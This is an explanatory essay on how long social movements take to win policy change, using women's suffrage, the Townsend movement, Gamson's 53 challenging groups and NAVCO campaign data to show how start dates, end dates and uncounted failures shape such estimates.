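# How long reform and protest movements took to win policy change

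## When a movement starts, when it wins, and how failures are counted

A social movement is sustained collective action by people with little routine access to power, aimed at changing society or policy. Examples include the movements against slavery and for women's votes, shorter working days and civil rights. Histories often give the number of years each movement took, and these numbers vary enormously. In 1995 Greenpeace called a boycott of Shell over its plans for the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and Shell gave way within weeks (Giugni 1998, *Was It Worth the Effort?*). American women held their first rights convention in 1848 but did not win a constitutional amendment on the vote until 1920.

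Some of that gap is real, because Shell had to reverse one decision, whereas an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. But figures for the same movement also differ by decades, depending on when the person counting says it started and won. Averages across movements depend heavily on whether they include the ones that failed.

A movement usually outlives the organisations inside it. The sociologist William Gamson used the term "challenging group" for a single organisation that mobilises outsiders and makes demands on a target it does not control. A campaign is a connected series of mass actions toward one political goal, and is usually shorter than the movement behind it. So a claim that "the movement took ten years" may describe only one campaign or the life of one group.

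Scholars also disagree about which organisations count as part of a movement. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, count those that try to make up for a lack of power by mobilising ordinary citizens for sustained action directed at the state. Their definition covers lobbying and lawsuits as well as marches, but excludes business and professional lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce. Burstein (1999), in *How Social Movements Matter*, saw no theoretical reason to separate movement organisations from interest groups. The choice could affect durations, since a trade association seeking a technical rule may need only one legislative session.

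### Where the count begins and ends

The first grievance is the earliest possible start date and the hardest to pin down, because people can live under a rule for generations before anyone organises against it. Counting from then measures how long the problem has existed, rather than how long the movement took. The founding of the first organisation is easier to document, though groups split, merge and rename themselves. The first mass action, such as a convention, strike or march, is when outsiders could see that a movement existed. The first bill has an exact date in the official record, but a sympathetic legislator may introduce one long before there is any pressure behind it, or only after decades of pressure.

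A movement's win, like its start, can be dated to several points. The end date could be when a demand reaches the agenda through a hearing or committee report, when it passes, when it takes effect, or when it is enforced, which may be years later. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, lists further difficulties, including that an effect may not last and that movements change their goals along the way. If a later legislature repeals a law, the date its supporters celebrated may not be the right end date.

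### American women's suffrage: 72, 42 or 30 years

The Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states from denying the vote "on account of sex". Three common ways of measuring how long the amendment took to win all end in August 1920, when Tennessee became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it.

| Start date | Years to 1920 | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
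| 1848, women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York | 72 | Public organising for women's rights, with the vote as one demand among several |
| 1878, first introduction in Congress of the amendment that passed | 42 | The time a specific text spent before Congress and the states |
| 1890, founding of the National American Woman Suffrage Association | 30 | The time one national organisation needed to reach its main goal |

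Seneca Falls is the usual starting point because it was the first women's rights convention, as the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Woman Suffrage* notes. The 72-year count therefore includes the years when activists were still working out what to ask for and whom to ask.

The 42-year count starts on 10 January 1878, the day Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage* gives for Senator Aaron Sargent of California introducing the amendment. The U.S. Senate's timeline records two earlier attempts from the debates of the late 1860s. Senator Edgar Cowan tried to add woman suffrage to a bill on voting in the District of Columbia and lost by 9 votes to 37. Senator Samuel Pomeroy then proposed an amendment basing the vote on citizenship, which the Senate set aside after three days. Starting with Pomeroy would add about a decade. The case for 1878 is that Sargent's resolution had the wording that eventually passed,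 so the count follows a single text from introduction to ratification.

At the 1878 committee hearing on that text, members read newspapers or stared at the ceiling while suffragists spoke, and then rejected the proposal, according to a U.S. Senate history. A select committee reported in favour in 1882. The Senate voted no in the first floor vote in 1887, according to *19th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that members introduced a suffrage resolution in every Congress from 1878 to 1919.

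Meanwhile, nine western states had woman suffrage by 1912 and New York followed in 1917, according to the National Archives' *19th Amendment at 100* (2020). President Wilson came to support the amendment in 1918. The House approved it on 21 May 1919 and the Senate on 4 June, and ratification took another fourteen months. Millions of women could already vote before the national win, so a count that dates success only to 1920 leaves out these earlier state victories.

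The 30-year figure is the easiest to misread because it counts from 1890, when two rival suffrage factions, divided over method, merged (HistoryNet). The new association inherited four decades of other people's work, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a cause takes from its beginning. Counting from 1916, by which time almost all the major suffrage organisations had united behind a constitutional amendment, gives only four years to ratification.

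The end date is as debatable as the start date. Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby certified the Nineteenth Amendment on 26 August 1920, about ten weeks before a presidential election, but some southern states still kept women from voting that November. Officials argued that the women had missed the registration deadline, which had passed before the amendment took effect. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on the political scientists Christina Wolbrecht and J. Kevin Corder, lists four such states: Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina. Time names only Mississippi and Georgia. Women in Georgia first voted in 1922.

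The amendment removed sex as a ground for refusing the vote but left every other ground in place, and most of the remaining exclusions came from those grounds rather than from deadlines. Many Native American women were not citizens until 1924, and the law barred Asian immigrants from citizenship until 1952. Puerto Rican women, whom the amendment did not cover, gained the vote in 1935. Across much of the South, officials used discriminatory rules to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and Congress addressed language barriers only in 1975. Race had been an open issue in the debate over the amendment, which Southern senators blocked for years because it would extend the vote to Black women.

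The Nineteenth Amendment came 72 years after Seneca Falls, but a count that ends when a Black woman in Mississippi could actually vote might run to 117 years.

### What counts as winning

Suffrage is a fairly easy case to judge, because the movement had one large demand and eventually got it. Many movements ask for one thing and get another. Gamson scored groups on acceptance, meaning opponents treated them as valid spokesmen, and on new advantages, meaning the people they spoke for gained what they had demanded. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Making an Impact*, thought this too narrow and used the Townsend movement as their main example.

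Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began organising older Americans in 1934. His plan would have used a sales tax to pay $200 a month to everyone aged sixty or over, provided that they did not work and that they spent the money within the month. The movement had about a million members at its peak in 1936. Neither Congress nor any state enacted the plan. In 1935, however, Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up a national old-age insurance programme and federal grants for state old-age assistance.

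By the demand-based measure, the Townsend movement failed, so its duration has no end date. If its pressure helped produce the 1935 act, it won a very large benefit for older people in about a year. Amenta and Young leave open whether it did. They proposed looking for collective benefits, meaning gains that reach a whole constituency, including people who never joined, whether or not those gains match the movement's stated goal. Amenta and colleagues used the idea again in their 2010 review and connected it to how states make policy.

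The standard also accounts for harm, which a scale from failure to success cannot. In the 1934 race for governor of California, the Townsend movement opposed Upton Sinclair, who promised pensions of $50 a month, because he would not endorse the Townsend Plan. It backed a conservative who endorsed the plan without committing himself to anything. Older Californians may have ended up worse off. The standard also gives no credit for favours that reach only a movement's leaders, or for a friendly resolution from a state legislature, which may please members but brings them no material benefit.

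Amenta and Young also rank benefits by how long they last. A one-off payment, such as the early bonus that First World War veterans won in 1936, ranks lowest. Most movements aim for the middle rank, a programme that keeps paying until someone repeals it. Gains that make later collective action more productive rank highest, and the standard example is the right to vote.

Measuring success by benefits to a constituency is less precise, because somebody has to decide who the constituency is and what is good for it. That is difficult for pensioners and more so for an animal rights movement. The end date is also harder to choose. Older Americans gained from the 1935 act, from state programmes that were in place everywhere by 1939, and from amendments in 1939 and 1950, and any of these could serve as the end of the Townsend count. Amenta and colleagues accept that asking whether a movement won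 its demand works well when it has one dominant political goal, and they give suffrage as an example. For timing, the sensible practice is probably to report separate dates for the demand and the benefit.

Their other tool is easier to apply. They divide policymaking into agenda setting, the content of the legislation, its passage and its implementation, since a movement may influence one stage but not the next. In the suffrage case, the content was settled first, in Sargent's wording of 1878. The favourable committee report of 1882 is a reasonable date for reaching the agenda. Passage through Congress took another 37 years, nearly all of the 42-year wait, and implementation continued until 1965 or 1975, depending on whose vote is at issue. A study that measured only the time to the agenda stage would have counted the same movement as a quick success.

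These dates don't show whether the movement caused the reform. Saying that suffragists "took" 72 years assumes that their work brought about the amendment. Any claim about how fast a movement works needs an argument about whether the change would have come anyway, later, or in another form, which is known as the attribution problem. The same conditions can produce both the protest and the law. The Depression made older people desperate enough to join Townsend, and it also gave Congress its own reasons to create pensions. Giugni (1999), in *How social movements matter*, adds that a reform may come from other social forces or from politicians who already wanted it. Even in the Brent Spar case, where the boycott and Shell's retreat came so close together, he would not rule out that a third party had persuaded Shell. Amenta and Young object on these grounds to Gamson's practice of crediting a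 group when its demands were mostly met within fifteen years of its demise.

### Counting the campaigns that did not win

A researcher who has good dates and no doubts about causes can still get the average badly wrong. Here are ten invented campaigns, each timed from its first mass action.

| Campaign | Years observed | Status at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Won |
| B | 6 | Won |
| C | 7 | Dissolved without winning |
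| D | 9 | Dissolved without winning |
| E | 10 | Won |
| F | 15 | Won |
| G | 18 | Still going |
| H | 25 | Won |
| I | 30 | Still going |
| J | 40 | Still going |

The five movements that won took 4, 6, 10, 15 and 25 years, an average of 12. This average leaves out movements that failed or are still waiting, such as Campaign J, which has been trying for forty years. Studying only the movements that won is called selection on success.

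Including the other five is not straightforward, because the researcher knows only the minimum time each would have taken. Campaign G, for example, needs more than 18 years, if it ever wins. Statisticians call such an incomplete duration censored. It would be wrong either to treat G's 18 years as a finished duration or to discard them.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, gets round this problem. Each time a campaign wins, researchers take all the campaigns that were still under observation and had not yet won, and calculate the share that remained without a win. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion of campaigns still waiting.

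| Year of a win | Campaigns still in the running | Share not winning that year | Proportion still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 8/9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 5/6 | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |
| 15 | 5 | 4/5 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |
| 25 | 3 | 2/3 | 53% × 2/3 = 36% |

Campaigns that did not win still affect the second column. Eight campaigns remain after year 6, but C and D dissolve before year 10, so E's win is one out of six. Campaign G counts in full up to year 18 and then drops out, which leaves three campaigns in the count when H wins.

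This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives much longer times than counting only the winners. The winners took 12 years on average, but only a third of all campaigns have won by year 12. The proportion still waiting does not fall below half until year 25, so the median time to victory is 25 years, compared with 10 among the winners alone. The average time without a win over the first forty years is the sum of the proportions still waiting each year: 4 years at 100%, 2 at 90%, 4 at 80%, 5 at 67%, 10 at 53% and 15 at 36%. On average, a campaign therefore spends about 23 of its first forty years without a win, nearly twice the winners' average of 12.

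The estimate assumes, somewhat questionably, that campaigns which drop out of the data had the same prospects as those that stayed. This is plausible for G, I and J, which left the data only because the study ended. It is optimistic for C and D, because groups often dissolve when their prospects are poor. A harsher method keeps C and D in the count permanently, as campaigns that can never win. The number still in the count at years 10, 15 and 25 then becomes 8, 7 and 5, and the proportion that have not yet won falls to 70%, 60% and 48%. The median stays at 25 years, but almost half of all campaigns now reach year 40 without winning.

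The hazard of success is the chance that a movement that has not yet won will win in a given year. The ten campaigns had five wins in a combined 164 years, or about 3% a year. The rate was 3.5% before year ten and 2.6% after, but five wins are too few for that difference to mean anything. With more cases, such a difference would be important, and an average duration would not reveal it. A rising hazard would mean that a thirty-year-old movement is more likely to win in the coming year than it was earlier, while a falling one would suggest that the winnable causes had mostly been won early.

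Researchers use such models to study real movements. Amenta and colleagues cite work by Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak on which states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a later proposal to amend the Constitution to ban sex discrimination. In such a model, a state that never ratified still contributes data for every year it did not ratify.

Most of the literature is less careful about which cases it includes. Giugni recommends studying failures as well as successes, but scholars gravitate to famous movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009. Of the 54 cases covered, 31 came from five very prominent American movement families, including labour, feminism and Black civil rights. More prominent movements also tended to have more influence. Among the three most prominent families, 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none,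 compared with 13 of 30 for all the rest, where one result was negative. Strictly speaking, this is selection on size and only partly on success, but it biases the results in the same direction.

An average of how long successful reforms took is most likely to leave out the slow ones. A historian calculating that average for American reforms in 1900 would have omitted the federal suffrage amendment, which had still not been adopted 52 years after Seneca Falls.

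## Fifty-three American protest groups, 1800 to 1945

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975, second edition 1990) is the best-known study of protest that did not select its cases for their success. Gamson followed 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945. Abigail Fuller notes that he chose them at random from the hundreds that existed in those years, and that 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought. That is a lower success rate than histories of famous causes suggest.

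*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) describes Gamson's book as a critique of pluralism, the view that American politics was open to any group that organised and pressed its case. Gamson wanted to know how outsiders fared and which kinds of organisation and tactics helped them. He did not set out to measure how long success took. Other researchers later used the same 53 groups to argue about when protest succeeds, but the data are much weaker for that purpose.

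### How Gamson scored the groups

Gamson counted an organisation as a challenging group only if it was trying to mobilise people who were not yet organised. This excluded established lobbies, as well as clubs that served only their own members.

Gamson treated a challenge as over when the group disbanded, when it stopped mobilising and trying to exert influence, or when its main opponents accepted it. Acceptance could mean consultation, negotiation, formal recognition, or positions for the group's members in the opponent's organisation. New advantages counted if they came during the challenge or within fifteen years after it ended. Combining acceptance and new advantages gives four possible outcomes.

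| | Won new advantages | Did not win new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not accept the group | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

In preemption, opponents concede much of what a group wants but refuse to deal with the group itself. Under co-optation, the group's leaders get a hearing, but the people they represent get little or nothing.

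Acceptance and new advantages mostly went together. Opponents accepted 25 groups, and 20 of those also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 groups that were never accepted. Acceptance may lead to gains, but it is just as possible that opponents become willing to talk once they have decided to give way. The four outcomes give little help in deciding between these explanations, and Giugni points out that Gamson barely used them in his analysis, which mostly treats acceptance and new advantages separately. Later scholars lost interest in acceptance altogether. Amenta and colleagues observe that democratic states generally recognise the organisations that challenge them, so recognition is weak evidence of influence.

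Even the overall success rate is approximate, because if 26 of 53 randomly chosen groups won, the true share among all such groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 63%.

The fifteen-year allowance is short for a long cause. If Gamson's rules had treated the 1890 merger of the two rival suffrage organisations as the end of their challenges, the period for counting new advantages would have ended in 1905, fifteen years before the Nineteenth Amendment. Gamson would probably have classed both groups as failures, although their movement won the vote.

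### Why the scores do not convert into years

Gamson's outcome scores do not show how long any of the 53 groups took to win new advantages. A "yes" means only that the gain came between the start of the challenge and fifteen years after its end. For a group that formed in 1900 and dissolved in 1910, the gain could have come at any time from 1900 to 1925.

The length of a challenge is a poor substitute for the time taken to win a gain. Because acceptance ends a challenge, the length for an accepted group measures the time to recognition, which may come well before or well after any material gain. For a group that collapsed, it measures how long the organisation survived. An average over all 53 groups would mix the two and describe neither. Measuring the time to a gain requires a separate date for the gain and a way to handle groups that never won one, since dropping them would bring back the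 problem of censoring.

Gamson relied on secondary sources wherever he could, and he admitted that in searching for patterns across the groups he had "ripped each from its historical context". That is reasonable for comparing a religious reform society with a trade union, but it is a serious drawback for studying time, because the year in which a group was active is part of the context he removed.

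Giugni lists several early critics who objected to the static design and the lack of attention to time-related variables. A score taken at the end of a challenge does not distinguish a group that won in two years from one that won in thirty.

### What went with success

Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with many. Groups that were centralised, had a bureaucratic structure and avoided splitting into factions also did better, as did those that offered selective incentives, meaning benefits that go only to members. Whether the times were quiet or turbulent made little difference, though political crises seemed to have some effect.

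These results fit resource mobilisation theory, which explains protest by the money, members and organisation a group can assemble rather than by how aggrieved people feel. They are less convincing as a guide to what a group should do, because Gamson mostly compared two factors at a time, such as centralisation and success, without controlling for others. Bureaucracy may also accompany success without causing it, since organisations tend to acquire offices, rules and paid staff as they age, and older groups may simply have had more years in which to win.

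The most quoted finding was that groups that used violence did better than average, while groups that only suffered it did badly. Gamson thought that readers had oversimplified this. In *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (1981), by Williams, Gamson and Tilly, he recalled that fewer than 30% of the groups, or fifteen at most, had any violent encounters. Some of these groups were victims who could not or did not fight back, and all of them failed. The rest fought, though it was not always clear who had started it, and they had a slightly better success rate than the whole sample. Violence was a central strategy for only one or two groups.

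Gamson read the pattern as a sign that groups turn to force when they are confident and impatient rather than desperate, and he refused to conclude that violence works. If he was right, the fighting may show that a win was already close. A table that records only whether a group fought and whether it won cannot settle this, because it leaves out the order of events. Studies of strikes, which offer many more cases, do not settle it either. Giugni cites work on Italy between 1878 and 1903 in which violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones, and work on France that found the opposite.

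### Goldstone's challenge: crises set the timing

Gamson printed his full dataset in the book, so others could check his conclusions. The most damaging check was Jack Goldstone's, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1980. He concluded that a group's organisation and tactics affected neither whether it succeeded nor when.

Part of Goldstone's case was about which groups belonged in the sample. Trade unions made up a large share of the 53, and it is hard to say where one challenging group stops and another begins. He proposed changes to the list, and later researchers ran their own tests with and without his changes.

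Goldstone's reanalysis also depended on separating reform groups from groups with displacement goals, meaning those that wanted to replace or destroy their opponents. A union can win higher wages while the employer stays in business, but a revolutionary party wins only by removing its opponents, so they have every reason to resist to the end. In an invented example that shows why the separation matters, three-quarters of reform groups win whatever their structure, and displacing groups never win.

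| | Reform groups | Displacing groups | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bureaucratic groups | 16 | 4 | 12 | 60% |
| 20 loosely organised groups | 8 | 12 | 6 | 30% |

Bureaucracy had no effect on success among these groups. The bureaucratic groups succeeded twice as often as the others, but the difference came entirely from their goals.

Goldstone used a stochastic model, in which chance decides the year a group wins. In the simplest such model, every group that has not yet won has the same chance of winning each year. If that chance is 5%, then 60% of groups are still waiting after ten years, 36% after twenty and 13% after forty. The median wait is about fourteen years, but the average is twenty because a few groups wait a very long time. The model produces many short and many long waits even if the groups do not differ in skill or structure.

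Goldstone found that well-organised groups were no more likely than others to succeed in any given year. He argued that researchers should look to broad national crises, which affect the whole political system at once, rather than to organisation.

This greatly affects how long groups take to win. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group has a 2% chance of winning in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in each year of a four-year crisis. A group founded three years before the crisis has a median wait of about six years, while an identical group founded twenty years before it has a median wait of about twenty-two. The second group takes longer only because it was founded earlier, and most of its wait is the time before a crisis it did not cause.

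If Goldstone is right, the number of years a movement took is a poor measure of how hard its demand was to win. It also cannot be used to estimate how long a new movement will take without some idea of when the next crisis will come, and no one can predict that from the histories of past groups.

His conclusion is closer to Gamson's than it first appears, since Gamson had also found signs that political crises mattered. They disagreed about whether anything under a group's control mattered as well. The evidence on timing is compatible with Gamson's view that it did, because a group has to last until the crisis arrives. Suppose that a loosely run organisation has a 5% chance of dissolving each year and a well-run one has a 1% chance. After twenty years, about 36% of the loosely run groups remain, against 82% of the well-run ones. If every survivor then has the same chance of winning when the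 crisis comes, organisation would have no visible effect on how quickly the surviving groups succeed, but it would still have a large effect on how many groups ever win.

Under Gamson's fifteen-year allowance, a group that dissolved shortly before a crisis could still receive credit for what the crisis produced, which makes survival look less important than it may have been.

### The replies and the later reanalyses

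Gamson answered in the same journal. In his 1981 essay, he recalled that Goldstone was concerned with the book's "unscientific" character and its failure to use certain statistical techniques. Gamson thought this missed the point because Goldstone, as a technician, had lost sight of the theoretical argument and the historical cases. He enjoyed the irony that he, a sociologist whom historians largely ignored and who had taken his groups out of their history, was now defending history against a sociologist with better mathematics.

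He had a point about the cases. In a sample this small, reclassifying a handful of groups from failure to success, or adding or removing a few, can change a result, and only knowledge of the particular groups can justify those changes. But an appeal to history does not answer the complaint that organisation had looked effective partly because of which groups were organised.

John Foley and Homer Steedly, who also entered the dispute in 1980, had already analyzed the same 53 groups in *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley 1979), using methods that weigh several factors together. They found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. According to Giugni, the factors that went with success were, in order of importance, goals that did not involve displacing established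 groups, the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions.

This supports Goldstone's point about displacement but keeps a role for organisation. The study provides little evidence for Gamson's finding about violence. Giugni's later review counts it among those that support that finding, presumably because of the result on sanctions, but sanctions can also include strikes and boycotts. Steedly and Foley wrote that violence is not much help in predicting a group's outcome, because established groups react to it so unpredictably.

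They also reported that their models explained most of the variation in success. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 53 groups and a long list of possible explanations, a model will fit some of the accidents of the sample along with any real pattern. Checking for this would require testing the models on groups that were not used to build them, and there was no second sample.

In 1981, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross compared how much a protest's outcome depended on the group itself, including its beliefs, goals and organisation, on third parties who supported or repressed it, and on the wider situation. They found that factors under the protesters' control mattered most, especially their beliefs and goals. Part of the apparent contradiction with Goldstone comes from how factors are classified. Seeking to destroy an opponent is a goal, so a study that counts displacement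 among the protesters' own choices will attribute much of the result to them. Goldstone could accept that groups with this goal lose and still deny that other groups can succeed sooner by reorganising.

Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof made the fullest attempt to resolve this dispute in 1992. They looked only at new advantages and ran their analysis on Gamson's original sample, a version with the changes Goldstone had suggested, and a version with changes of their own. This was sensible, since the dispute was partly about which groups belonged in the sample. Displacement goals and factions again stood out as the factors associated with failure, and they called for a model that "incorporates both strategy and structural constraints".

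The result on displacement is the most robust finding in the debate, though it follows partly from how success was measured. An employer or government is unlikely to accept that a group intending to abolish it speaks for a legitimate interest, and a group that aims to replace its opponent cannot get most of what it wants through a concession. Estimates of timing should therefore separate these groups from reformers, because an average over both would not describe either well.

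The finding on factions is harder to interpret. A split could well cause defeat, because it wastes members and money and gives opponents someone to play off against the group. But people also fall out when they are losing. The finding fits both explanations unless it shows whether the split came before or after the group's other setbacks. Alliances raise the same problem, since potential allies prefer to join a group that seems likely to win.

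### How much 53 groups can say about time

Even with an exact date for each of the 26 gains, the sample would be small for estimating how long groups waited. If the chance of success were constant from year to year, an estimated median wait of fifteen years would have an uncertainty range of about ten to twenty-two years. Comparisons between types of group would be even less reliable. If the 26 gains were split equally between centralised and decentralised groups, one type would have to succeed at more than twice the annual rate of the other before the difference clearly exceeded what chance could produce.

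That weakens Goldstone's conclusion as well as Gamson's. Goldstone reports that organisation made no difference to timing, but it could have made a fairly large one. If a method of organising raised a group's annual chance of success by half, the effect would probably not be detectable in a sample of this size, though it would matter a great deal to anyone running a campaign.

The 53 cases provide less information than 53 independent cases would. The sociologist Morris Zelditch, whose review Giugni summarises, questioned whether they were independent, since one group's success may depend on the fate of another in the sample. The clearest risk is among the unions, because a single change in labour law could make several of them successes at once, and a table would count each one separately. The problem is worse if Goldstone is right, because a crisis that helps every group in the field is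 also a single event. There were few national crises between 1800 and 1945, so a claim about their effect rests on a handful of episodes, however many groups lived through them.

Later projects were designed to take time into account. A research group of the European Consortium for Political Research studied 180 protest groups in six nations between 1960 and 1980, aiming to follow conflicts as they developed and to compare countries. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* introduces a newer dataset that records the duration of 1,452 movements around the world from 1789 to 2019.

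A larger sample of groups would still not show how long movements took, however. Such a sample includes latecomers, like the suffrage association founded in 1890, alongside groups that did the early work and disappeared long before the law changed. It does not add the early groups' years to those of the latecomers. Even a precise median for groups could therefore be much shorter than the time their causes took to win. It could occasionally be longer, where old organisations took up new demands and won them quickly.

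Gamson avoided selecting groups for their success, but his sample also excludes people with a grievance who never organised. To find them, a researcher has to sample places where protest might have started. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes a study that did this with American communities facing risky proposed projects. There was little conflict, although decades of scholarship would lead one to expect a good deal, and in almost a third of the cases the community came to see the project as a source of jobs.

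## Campaigns against governments and what the datasets time

Researchers have much better dates for campaigns against governments than for Gamson's 53 groups. The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) project gives start and end dates for hundreds of campaigns, including many that failed. Studies based on it report that about half of nonviolent campaigns win within three years, which seems fast compared with the 72 years from Seneca Falls to the Nineteenth Amendment. Much of the difference comes from when NAVCO's coders date the start of a campaign and from what the campaigns wanted.

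### What NAVCO covers

NAVCO began with the 323 campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which found that nonviolent campaigns were about twice as likely as violent ones to achieve their goals. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) describes how later versions changed what each entry covers as well as the range of years. Version 1 has one entry per campaign, while version 2 has one for each year of a campaign, so researchers can see whether it grew or shrank before it ended. Version 3 lists individual events, including those before and after a campaign (Waging Nonviolence, *New data offers insights into the dynamics of nonviolent resistance*, 2018).

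| Version | What one entry covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A campaign | 323 campaigns, 1900–2006 |
| 2.0 | One year of a campaign | 250 campaigns, 1945–2006 |
| 2.1 | One year of a campaign | 389 campaigns, 1945–2013 |
| 3.0 | An event | Over 120,000 events in 21 countries, 1991–2012 |
| 1.3 | A campaign | 622 campaigns, 1900–2019 |
| 1.4 | A campaign | 627 campaigns, 1900–2021 |

Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists version 1.4 without a release date.

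The project's Harvard page, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project*, almost certainly reverses NAVCO's scope by mistake. It describes coverage that "excludes maximalist campaigns", meaning those that seek to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The Mershon Center (2022) at Ohio State University has nearly the same sentence with "is limited to" in place of "excludes", and Chenoweth and Shay also describe NAVCO as a record of maximalist campaigns.

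The codebook for version 2.0 mostly supports that reading, but besides the three maximalist goals it has codes for institutional reform, policy change and greater autonomy. Figures in *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson 2018), a McGill University master's thesis, imply that about a sixth of the campaign-years had one of these lesser goals. In one of Williamson's models, campaigns for regime change had about twice the odds of winning in a given year as campaigns with lesser goals. That second group mixes policy protests with fights for autonomy, though, so it doesn't represent reform movements well.

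### When the count starts and stops

In NAVCO 2.0, a campaign starts when coordinated actions with at least 1,000 participants occur within a year of each other. It ends when it succeeds, or when its biggest events draw fewer than 1,000 people. Williamson counts a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goals or won significant concessions within a year of its peak. He combined the two outcomes because the coders had trouble telling them apart, and doing so raises the number of successes by about a fifth.

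A campaign's recorded duration does not start with a founding meeting, a petition or a march of 300 people, so most durations leave out the years in which activists find allies and settle on a demand. The rule can also divide one movement into several campaigns, because the count restarts if turnout collapses and later recovers.

The Global Nonviolent Action Database at Swarthmore College also distinguishes campaigns from the broader movements they belong to. It includes the Montgomery bus boycott as a case, but not the American civil rights movement as a whole. Its compilers warn that a movement may have existed for years before the campaign they describe.

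The effect is clear in Peru, where NAVCO 2.0 dates the campaign against President Alberto Fujimori entirely to 2000. Large protests followed the fraudulent first round of an election on 9 April. A three-day demonstration in Lima at his inauguration in late July began several months of coordinated protest. On 14 September, television showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman, and on 20 November Fujimori fled to Japan and faxed his resignation.

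The campaign against Alberto Fujimori took under four months from the Lima demonstration, or a little over seven from the first round of the election. It took three years if counted from 1997, when opponents mobilised briefly for a referendum on whether he could stand again, and eight if counted from 1992, when he took authoritarian power in a coup against his own congress. Williamson adds that the bribery video makes it hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the result.

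### How quickly the campaigns won

*Speeding Up Success* (2025), by Ilker Kalin and colleagues, provides the most direct estimate of speed, based on 381 campaigns from 1945 to 2013. According to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster*, 30% of the nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals within a year of launch and 51% within three years, compared with 9% and 13% of the violent campaigns.

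The university's summary does not specify whether these are raw shares or survival estimates, which can differ a good deal. For example, if 30 of 100 nonviolent campaigns win in the first year, 30 collapse at the end of it, and 12 of the remaining 40 win over the next two years, the raw share of winners is 42%, but a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which treats the collapsed campaigns as censored, is 51%. If the published 51% is a survival estimate, the share of campaigns that won could be quite a bit lower.

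Either kind of figure is probably too high, because NAVCO is likely to have missed many failures. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that a nonviolent campaign that brings down a government is recorded in histories, while one that fades may attract no international attention. Failed rebellions are harder to overlook because people die in them. He cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the original data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data had gaps but suggested that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion.

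Campaigns that the authorities crush in their first weeks are especially likely to be missing from NAVCO, since they may never reach its threshold of 1,000 people. If 20 such failures were missing for every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the dataset, counting them would lower a one-year success rate of 30% to 25%.

Dworschak also found that adding, on average, a single failed nonviolent campaign could overturn the main statistical result of *Why Civil Resistance Works*. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argue that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence in an August 2026 working paper. The dispute is about whether nonviolence works better than violence, not how long it takes, but the duration studies use the same family of datasets.

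*Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) reports that violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as nonviolent campaigns on average. Both mass defections by the security forces and brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, so a short average length doesn't necessarily mean quick success.

Chenoweth and Shay found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen since 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. Kalin and colleagues' sample ends in 2013, so a 30% chance of winning within a year is not a safe estimate for the next campaign.

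Kalin and colleagues link faster success to high participation, especially at the start, and to support from major powers. A monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC, 2021) found little evidence that outside support was either necessary or sufficient for success. The two findings are compatible, because support could shorten a campaign that might have won without it. High participation and major-power support could also be partly a result of approaching victory, as could alliances among Gamson's groups.

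Kalin suggests that activists may do better to build a broad base before they launch visible action. This could well be good advice, but following it would shorten the recorded campaign without necessarily shortening the struggle. Two years of quiet recruitment followed by one year of mass protest would appear in NAVCO as a one-year campaign.

### Whether time works against a campaign

Williamson tested whether a campaign's chances depend on how long it has already lasted. He treated each year of the 250 campaigns in NAVCO 2.0 as a separate observation and estimated the hazard of success, controlling for factors such as campaign size, goals and repression. A nonviolent campaign had about a 25% chance of winning in its first year, but only about 10% in its tenth. For violent campaigns, the chance fell by less than one percentage point over those ten years. The nonviolent advantage was statistically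 clear only until the seventh or eighth year.

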